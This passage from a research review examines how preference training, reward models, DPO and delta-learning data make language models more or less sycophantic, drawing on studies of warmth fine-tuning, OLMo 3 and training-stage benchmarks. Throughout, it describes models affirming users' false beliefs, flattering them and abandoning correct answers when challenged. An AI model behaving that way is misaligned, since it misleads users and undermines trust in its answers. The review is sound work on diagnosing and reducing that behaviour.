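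Real raters also don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the link still holds if the errors are small enough. Suppose all the true and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. Their theorem then guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement if $B(x)$ is above 0.22, which corresponds to a uniform preference of about 55%. With larger errors, the gap can favour corrections instead. They construct an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences in which $B(x)$ is 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives corrections a slightly higher average score.

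### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Even if raters fit the formula perfectly and prefer agreement in most comparisons, $B(x)$ may not be positive. It averages log-odds, so a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many weak preferences for it.

Suppose that all corrections are equally good. 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Overall, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds of beating a correction are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, so the average across all agreeing answers is −0.09. Corrections therefore have a higher average reward, and sufficiently weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement.

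This exception disappears under stronger optimisation. With a beta of 1, agreement in the example rises from 20% to 25%, because the model drops the bad agreeing answer and gives the others more often. Agreement falls only if beta is above about 10. When all corrections have the same score, as in the construction by Shapira and colleagues, a majority for agreement always raises agreement if beta is 1 or less.

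The result is different if the corrections vary in quality. Suppose all agreeing answers are equally good, nine in ten corrections lose to them 60% of the time, and the tenth is clear enough to win 99% of the time. Raters still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, and $B(x)$ is still −0.09. But with a beta of 1, agreement falls from 20% to 2%, because the model learns to give the excellent correction. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of training just from what raters choose most often, and a few very good corrections may affect the model more than many mediocre ones.

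### Testing the prediction with reward models

Shapira and colleagues looked for this reward gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used questions from Sharma and colleagues in which the user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they told a language model to support the user in 64 answers and to be accurate in another 64, then scored all 128 with the reward models.

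The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from another language model, which had received no special instructions. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A pattern like this was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The result is still informative because a gap measured on deliberately written answers also predicted the effect on a different model's ordinary answers.

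They also found that this language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but comparing a single pair of models can't show that a reward gap caused the increase.

The two sets of instructions may also have produced different styles. In the example Shapira and colleagues print, the agreeing answer reassures the user ("you're basically right"), while the correction is blunter. They acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for encouraging answers. A stylistic preference like this can raise agreement by itself. A few prompts also contain no factual error. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

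Earlier results from Sharma and colleagues also show that optimisation can increase or reduce sycophancy. When they used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and became more likely to praise work that the user liked. The two tests used different prompts and optimisation methods, and either difference could have affected the results.

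The same reward model was also weak at filtering out sycophancy when most of the available answers were sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model selected was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always selecting a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%.

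### Why raters might favour agreement

A rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's false belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this second cause should be strongest when raters judge answers to their own prompts. They conjecture that data collected this way produce more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but they did not test this.

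The human datasets offer some indirect support. Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral and personal claims. The HH-RLHF crowd workers, who played the part of a user, showed a much weaker preference. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and language models, and any of these could explain the difference. A proper test would randomly assign the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to others, and record what both groups believed beforehand.

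Using independent raters would solve only part of the problem. In the misconceptions experiment, crowd workers chose some of the sycophantic answers even though they had not written the prompts. They had no access to the internet or other fact-checking tools, so they could miss a persuasive falsehood. Some may have held the misconception too. Sharma and colleagues suggest helping raters to judge answers or combining the views of more people, but adding more people helps only if most of them recognise the error.

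Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another cause, the raters' mental state while they work. People who label distressing material or work under constant pressure might come to prefer emotionally validating answers. If strain shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction, averaging their labels does not remove the bias. For example, if strained raters supply 30% of the labels and choose the validating answer 70% of the time, while the others choose it 50% of the time, the overall rate is 56%.

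This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test of it and note that most public evidence about strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, while little covers people who compare chatbot answers. They also distinguish the effect from sycophancy, since a strained rater could reward emotional warmth whether or not the answer endorses a false belief. If the effect exists, it may influence tone more directly than agreement.

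### Whether pairwise comparisons can avoid the problem

Cheng (2026) argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that the comparisons themselves cause the problem. Whether one answer is better than another depends on the user, the situation and many qualities that affect one another. A single choice between two answers loses most of this information, but it tends to capture agreement with the user because that is a simple feature. Cheng concludes that "no amount of preference data can eliminate this problem" and recommends that developers instead collect judgements about what is wrong with an answer. In Cheng's view, errors are separate and checkable, so a growing list of prohibitions gradually rules out bad answers.

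This argument is partly right. Shapira and colleagues already assume unlimited data in their theory, so more comparisons from raters who favour agreement would not remove the bias.

The theory also implies that training on comparisons can reduce sycophancy if raters prefer corrections clearly enough in mixed pairs. The reward then favours corrections, and optimisation reduces agreement. Pandey's DPO experiment nearly eliminated Mistral's sycophancy, which shows that pairwise comparisons can contain the information needed to reduce it. But the experiment's labels came from known answers, so it provides little evidence about what ordinary raters would choose.

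Asking raters what is wrong with an answer has a similar weakness, because they still have to notice the error. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't mark "Yes, the capital is Sydney" as false. The question might encourage raters to check more carefully, but Cheng presents no experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback. Some kinds of sycophancy also aren't discrete errors. Whether a model has reassured an anxious student too much depends on the context, and Cheng says this same dependence on context makes positive preferences hard to specify. Cheng accepts that tone and helpfulness may be hard to capture in negative rules, and would keep preference training for them.

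Cheng's main practical example, constitutional AI, is also weaker than it looks. Many of its principles are prohibitions, but the method still applies them through pairwise comparisons. Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, which was trained with this method, is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. In their tests, however, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it, and users' suggested answers affected GPT-4 less than any other model tested.

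## How a reward for style can raise agreement

Preference training can make a model agree with users more often even if raters don't care about agreement. If the model's agreeing answers are usually warmer than its corrections, a reward for warmth makes agreement more common too. In the best-known experiment on warmth, models trained to be warmer affirmed more false beliefs. However, that experiment did not use preference training, and a more recent study disputes that warmth was the cause.

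### Three explanations for a higher sycophancy score

Suppose developers train a model on human comparisons and its score on a sycophancy test rises. Raters may have rewarded agreement itself, or a style, such as warmth, that tends to accompany it. Or the model may agree with users no more often than before, and its score may have risen only because its tone is friendlier.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they need different remedies. If raters like agreement, developers need better judgements about substance. If raters only like warmth, developers need comparisons that separate warmth from agreement. If the test is flawed, changing the training data may make the model colder without making it more honest.

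### A reward for warmth alone

The four possible answers about Australia's capital show how a reward for style can raise agreement. Suppose that the model starts with the probabilities in the second column below. Warm answers earn a reward of 1, plain answers earn nothing, and beta is 1. Multiplying the probabilities of the warm answers by $e^1 = 2.72$ and rescaling gives the best model:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
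|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 50% | 30% |
| Warm correction | 10% | 16% |
| Plain agreement | 10% | 6% |
| Warm agreement | 30% | 48% |

Agreement rises from 40% to 54%, although a warm correction earns the same reward as a warm agreement. The reward for warmth can arise without raters who enjoy it, because leakage can give warmth a positive weight even when every label is correct.

The covariance formula for agreement explains the increase. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and $W$ be 1 for a warm one, with both 0 otherwise. If the reward is $W$, the change in the rate of agreement is

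$$\frac{(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(A,W)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{W/\beta}\big]}.$$

Here the covariance is 0.30 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.14, so agreement rises by 1.72 × 0.14/1.69, or 14 percentage points. If warmth and agreement were independent in the starting model, the covariance would be zero and agreement would stay at 40% while the share of warm answers rose from 40% to 64%. If the model's corrections were usually warmer than its agreements, the same reward would reduce agreement.

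A reward for warmth makes the model choose warm answers more often but doesn't change how often those answers agree with the user. A reward for agreement does. The next table compares the two, again with a reward of 1 and a beta of 1:

| What earns the reward | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, warm answers | Agreement, plain answers | Share of warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 75% | 17% | 40% |
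| Warmth | 54% | 75% | 17% | 64% |
| Agreement | 64% | 89% | 35% | 54% |
| Both | 76% | 89% | 35% | 76% |

A reward for warmth, however strong, can't raise agreement above 75%, the rate among warm answers. A reward for agreement has no such limit, and with a beta of 0.1 it would raise agreement to over 99%. In the table, a reward for agreement also makes the model warmer, so a warmer model is not evidence that raters rewarded warmth.

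Raters' choices can be just as misleading. If raters care only about warmth, they choose a random agreeing answer from the starting model over a random correction 63% of the time. A preference for warmth could therefore produce an apparent preference for agreement as large as the one in HH-RLHF and Arena. Telling the two preferences apart requires comparing equally warm answers, or using a regression with a good measure of warmth.

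A reward for warmth can outweigh a preference for honesty. Suppose raters choose the answer that corrects the user 64% of the time when both answers are equally warm. That preference is equivalent to a reward of 0.58 for correcting the user, which just offsets the reward for warmth, so agreement stays at 40%. If raters' preference for corrections is weaker, training raises agreement.

The calculation assumes that the model chooses among four fixed answers and that training reaches the optimum. In a real language model, the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so learning to be warm in one conversation may change how the model responds to a false claim in another.

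### Training models to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether learning a warm style has this effect. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. They used supervised fine-tuning, without preference pairs or a reward model.

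The researchers tested the models on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, expressed an emotion, or did both. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

Much of this was a general loss of accuracy. The warm models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. If sycophancy excludes mistakes that a model would make anyway, only about 4 of the 11 points count as additional sycophancy. Sadness increased the gap to 11.9 points even when the warm models had no false belief to agree with.

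Ibrahim and colleagues tested other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the effect on plain questions only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model dropped 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause a large loss of accuracy.

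The warm replies differed in more than tone. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions. These required GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, but also to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and write as if to a trusted friend. Validating feelings is close to affective sycophancy, so the models may have learned to support the user as well as to sound friendly. The experiment still shows that models can become more likely to endorse false claims after training on replies meant to keep their facts unchanged.

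Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when they want to seem warm, and that models learn this association from human writing. In a test that offers some support for this, they instructed three of the original models to be warm instead of fine-tuning them. Accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so these models must already have linked warmth with less accurate answers to some extent.

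### A challenge to the warmth result

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the training conversations did more damage than the warmth. They built a larger dataset from the same kind of conversations, 15,870 in all, and trained three models on it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used warm rewrites. The table gives the results on two of the factual tests and a sycophancy test, where a higher score always means a better result:

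| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| General knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% |
| Non-sycophantic answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
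| | Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy in all six factual comparisons, and training on warm replies reduced it further in only two. For these models and tests, warmth itself therefore did not consistently reduce accuracy. Models trained on warm replies also did slightly better than those trained on the originals on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Models trained on replies whose tone varied with the subject did best on that test, so tone may still matter.

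The sycophancy results are much less informative because all three models gave sycophantic answers more than 93% of the time before this training, which left little room for an increase. On the 900-question test, Llama's two trained versions differed by only about five answers. The study therefore can't rule out that warmth increases agreement in models that usually resist false claims.

The two studies also used different controls. Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm rewrites with cold ones, while Shi and colleagues compared warm rewrites with the original replies. The studies differed in dataset size, most of their models and the format of some questions as well. Training the same models on cold, original and warm versions of the same replies would show whether warmth reduces accuracy, coldness improves it, or both.

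### How closely warmth and agreement go together

The effect of a reward for style depends on which styles accompany agreement in a model's own answers, and this varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), 13 models played characters with different levels of agreeableness. In nine models, more agreeable characters were also more sycophantic, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the correlation was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, and the smallest Qwen model was sycophantic whichever character it played. Some positive correlation is unsurprising, because an agreeable character tends to go along with other people as well as speak pleasantly.

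People don't always find a more sycophantic answer warmer. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies to people in personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged from critical through neutral and affirmative to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants found critical replies the least warm, but in most conditions their warmth ratings fell once replies became openly sycophantic. A reward for perceived warmth might therefore discourage criticism without encouraging the most extreme flattery.

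### Why length may have the opposite effect

Longer answers are not necessarily more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged at fault. An AI judge marked 39% of the replies as endorsing the person's behaviour. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, these replies were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation than telling them they were right.

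If this pattern holds within a model's answers to each prompt, a reward for length should reduce endorsement and a length penalty could increase it. But the data are observational, so they don't show that shortening a reply would make it more sycophantic. Two of the eight models also didn't follow the overall pattern in a comparison of average lengths.

The pattern may not hold for other kinds of prompt either. In the misconceptions experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the sycophantic answers were more detailed than the bare corrections, so a reward for length would have favoured agreement. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model that learned to exploit a reward model's bias towards verbosity also became more sycophantic, and vice versa. Developers therefore need to measure the association on the prompts and models they plan to use.

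### When a sycophancy test measures style

A test that sometimes counts warm answers as sycophantic can show an increase in sycophancy when agreement hasn't changed. Suppose that warmth and agreement are independent, and that a judge flags every agreeing answer and mistakenly flags 20% of warm corrections. Before training, 40% of answers agree and 24% are warm corrections, so the measured sycophancy rate is 44.8%. After training with the same reward for warmth as before, 40% still agree but about 39% are warm corrections, so the measured rate rises to 47.7%.

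Human ratings of sycophancy also correlate with ratings of style. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic (correlation 0.32) and more agreeable (0.47). These correlations might mean that people confuse warmth with sycophancy, or that warm chatbots actually agree more.

The scale has separate parts for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less, while those who rated it as more excited trusted it more. An overall score combines these parts, so it can hide which behaviour has changed.

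Even measures that ignore tone can give different results. For the Reddit conflicts, Lamparth and colleagues used two labels, an AI judge's reading of each reply and the model's verdict, given in a separate query, on whether the person was at fault. The labels matched in only 72.1% of cases. The difference in length was clear with the judge's label, but with the verdict it was 15 characters, with a confidence interval that included zero. Because the queries were separate, a model could blame the person in its verdict and still endorse their behaviour in the longer reply.

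Ibrahim and colleagues scored answers for factual correctness, so their results are less likely to come from mistaking tone for sycophancy. They used GPT-4o to score the answers and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones.

### An experiment that would separate style from agreement

A two-by-two experiment could test how much of the increase comes from style and how much from agreement. For each false claim, researchers would write a plain correction, a warm correction, a plain agreement and a warm agreement. The answers would have similar lengths and levels of detail, and the warm versions would differ from the plain ones only in tone. Raters would then compare all six possible pairs. With $A$ and $W$ defined as before, the researchers could fit the score

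$$r = aA + wW + iAW$$

to the choices. The weight $a$ measures the preference for agreement between plain answers, and $w$ measures the preference for warmth between corrections. The interaction $i$ shows whether warmth adds more to an agreeing answer than to a correction. If raters care only about style, $a$ and $i$ will be close to zero.

The researchers would then train four copies of the same model on an equal number of preference pairs, with the same loss and beta:

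- One copy learns from style pairs in which the warmer answer wins. Both answers are corrections in half the pairs and agreements in the other half.
- One learns from pairs with equal warmth in which the agreeing answer wins.
- One learns from a mixture of both kinds of pair.
- A control copy learns from the same answers with random labels.

To keep tone from influencing the measurement, the judge would see only the factual claim in each reply, such as the city the model named. A separate test would measure warmth. As in Pandey's experiment, some prompts would come from users who are right.

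If the copy trained on warmth agrees more often overall, but no more often within its warm answers or within its plain ones, the increase comes from giving more warm answers. If it agrees more often within each style, training on warmth has changed how the model responds to false claims, which the calculation with four fixed answers does not predict. Repeating the experiment with a starting model whose warmth and agreement are unrelated would provide another check, because giving more warm answers should then not change how often the model agrees.

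No one appears to have run this experiment in full. The closest study is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which 804 people each read about a conflict and one AI reply. The researchers separately varied whether the reply was sycophantic and whether its style was human-like or machine-like. Sycophancy raised the reply's rated quality by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated effect of a human-like style was 0.32 points, and the interaction between sycophancy and style was −0.39, but neither was statistically significant.

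These ratings suggest that people reward agreement itself, at least in personal conflicts. They don't rule out an effect of style, because the estimate for style was about half the estimate for sycophancy, and the study may have been too small to detect an effect of that size. A human-like style is also not the same as a warm one. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

A student project, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira's *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2025), trained a model on stylised preferences. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote new chosen answers in a sycophantic, authoritative or persuasive tone, while the rejected answers stayed the same. Because the chosen and rejected answers came from different writers, they differed in more than style. After training, the sycophantic version often praised users instead of answering their questions,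 but the project did not measure how often it agreed with false beliefs.

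## What the source of the data and the training stage contribute

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when the chosen answers agree with users no more often than the rejected ones. This happened with OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers used a large model to write many of the chosen answers and a small model to write the matching rejected ones. But OLMo 3 already did badly on some sycophancy tests before preference training, and that training has not consistently made other open models more sycophantic.

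### When one model writes every chosen answer

Developers can build preference pairs without raters or judges by assuming that a stronger model writes better answers. A strong model and a weak model from the same family answer each prompt, and the developers label the strong model's answer as chosen. Geng and colleagues proposed this method, called delta learning, in 2025.

The label then records only which model wrote the answer. Let $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ be the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give answer $y$ to a prompt. For two answers in unknown order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first is the chosen one:

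$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of $\log\,(p_C/p_R)$. An answer gets a high reward when it is more typical of the strong model than of the weak one, in style as well as accuracy. When many models write the answers, each model's habits can appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so those habits predict the labels less well.

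### The increase in OLMo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers to multiple-choice questions when challenged with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." None of the 11 challenges suggested another answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly at first, so the questions were fairly easy.

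OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

The DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues trained the model only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 38.1% (35% in the paper's text). Training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 judged gave a rate of 21.1%.

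The researchers then swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, and the rate fell to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the contrast between the two writers caused the increase, because the prompts and answers were the same in both runs. But swapping the labels also damaged the model. Its accuracy on all the questions was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels, partly because a fifth of its responses contained no readable answer.

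The result was similar for a second model, Tülu 3 8B, also from the Allen Institute. Its rate was 11.4% before DPO and 7.0% after. Its developers had used a GPT judge to label answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate after DPO was 27.0%.

### Do the writers pass on their own sycophancy?

Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B in the same test (13.6% compared with 0.6%). Blank and colleagues propose that the model in training, the student, learns this difference. To test this, they trained 15 new students on answers from other pairs of writers in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

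The choice of predictor follows from the reward $\log\,(p_C/p_R)$, but only with a large approximation, because the reward concerns answers to the training prompts, while the sycophancy rates come from a kind of conversation that rarely appears in the training data.

The writers' sycophancy is also hard to separate from their size. A regression on the published rates for all 16 pairs of writers gives an R² of 0.77 for the sycophancy ratio and 0.82 for the ratio of the writers' parameter counts. The two explanations make opposite predictions for four of the students:

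| Chosen writer (own rate) | Rejected writer (own rate) | Student's rate (12.5% before DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

With the Qwen writers, sycophancy rose when the larger model wrote the chosen answers, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one. The OLMo 2 results go the other way and favour the explanation by Blank and colleagues. The differences between the OLMo 2 students are smaller, but they are a fairer test because the writers' own sycophancy rates are so far apart. Sixteen pairs from three families are too few to settle the question.

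Other results suggest that the students learned something narrower than general sycophancy. The researchers also used six challenges in which the user named a wrong answer, such as "But isn't the answer B?" Qwen3-32B gave in to these slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54% compared with 59%). The Tülu 3 student trained on their answers became less likely to give in to such challenges (60%, down from 71%), even though it gave in more often when the user named no answer. The OLMo 3 student with swapped labels almost never changed its answer in the main test, but it gave in 82% of the time when the user named a wrong answer.

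Qwen3-0.6B's very low rate in the main test may therefore reflect a weak model's tendency to repeat its first answer unless the user supplies a replacement, rather than firmness. A student that learns to avoid the weak model's habits might then become more willing to revise its answers. This is one possible explanation, which the study did not test.

### Other training methods

DPO was not the only method that increased sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on the full preference dataset with six other methods that contrast good answers with bad ones, and with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone:

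| Training method | Abandons correct answers | No readable answer after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.5% | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 49% |

The results for APO-Down and IPO are unreliable because so many of their responses were unreadable. The results for the other methods still show that the problem occurs with losses other than DPO. It also does not require a reference model, since SimPO and ORPO do not use one.

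Supervised fine-tuning increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. It trains a model on the chosen answers alone, while contrastive methods such as DPO also train it on how those answers differ from the rejected ones. Training on these differences can make a student more sycophantic than the model it learns from. OLMo 3 ended up more than twice as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B, which had written many of its chosen answers.

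### Searching the preference data

Blank and colleagues found almost no sign that the chosen answers were themselves sycophantic, which would have been the obvious explanation. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns, and the user made a factual correction in only 11 pairs. None of these showed a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure.

An AI judge also checked all the pairs for agreement with the user's stated views, and found it in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false view, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time, so the labels clearly favoured correcting the user. According to the theory by Shapira and colleagues, such labels should reduce sycophancy on prompts of the same kind. The theory does not cover other situations, such as a challenge to an earlier answer, where sycophancy rose.

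Filtering the data did little to reduce sycophancy either. The researchers measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then removed the 60,000 training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the most similar direction. In earlier work by Xiao and Aranguri, removing 30,000 pairs with this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour.

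A second method scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made a student no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset.

Tests with random samples of the Qwen pairs support this. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 pairs, 27.3% on 50,000, and 31.1% on 75,000, which is about the same as with the full DPO dataset. To lower the rate much, a filter would therefore have to remove most of the data, unless it could find pairs that matter much more than average. Two filters failed, but such pairs may still exist.

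These results do not show that style caused the increase in sycophancy. Answers by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B also differ in accuracy, detail and how well they follow instructions, and Blank and colleagues did not vary these separately. To test the role of style, they would need to rewrite both models' answers in a common style without changing the content, and see whether sycophancy still increased.

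### Style differences between two writers

Data from a single pair of writers can certainly contain strong style cues. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one style feature predicts the label. If the chosen writer uses the feature in a share $p_C$ of its answers and the rejected writer in a share $p_R$, and they write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature has an accuracy of

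$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_C-p_R|.$$

For example, if the model that writes the chosen answers uses bold text in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses it in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen answer 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this figure. The average can also hide stronger cues. If the first model uses bold text more than the second in mathematics, and less by the same amount in personal advice, bold text predicts nothing overall but still predicts the chosen answer within each subject.

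Drawing answers from many models weakens a cue if the models' use of it is unrelated to their quality. If better models also tend to write longer answers, adding more models does not remove the link between length and quality, and mean bias remains.

The researchers tested how well style separates real answers to school mathematics problems by the model that wrote them. A simple classifier used 11 formatting features, such as bullet points, bold text and the markers around a final answer, but not length. Its AUROC was 83% for one pair of OLMo 2 writers, where 50% is chance, and 100% for another pair of models, chosen to illustrate an extreme case. Length was also a strong cue for some writers. Qwen3-32B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 81% of pairs, with a median difference of 524 characters. The same two models wrote the OLMo 3 data, but from different prompts.

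Curci and colleagues also trained six small models on one set of prompts with two versions of the answers. In the original version, an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. In the other, the chosen answers came from Qwen3-4B and the rejected ones from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Average scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following rose by 2.2 percentage points with the original data and fell by 0.4 with the Qwen3 data. In wider tests that included answers from other models, the trained models learned to predict which answer was labelled as chosen much more accurately when the data came from a single pair of models than when a judge had ranked the answers. They had evidently learned something that identified the chosen answers but didn't improve their own.

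To test whether more variety would help, the researchers drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which answer counted as chosen. Three out of four students did better than the average for single pairs, though the gains were still well below those from the original data. The larger pool changed the quality of the answers as well as the variety of styles, so the improvement is only indirect evidence about style.

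Together, the studies by Curci and colleagues and by Blank and colleagues make it plausible that style cues contributed to OLMo 3's sycophancy. However, the first did not measure sycophancy, the second did not measure style, and no experiment has yet connected the two.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training comes late in a model's development, so some sycophancy may already be present. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 3B, using versions saved at successive stages of training.

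They used three benchmarks. SycEval disputes a model's correct answers to mathematics and medical questions. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model which of two positions it supports. A score of 50% there means that it sides with users half the time. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in personal advice, including emotional validation, avoidance of direct guidance, and acceptance of the user's assumptions. A higher score always means more sycophancy:

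| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
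| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

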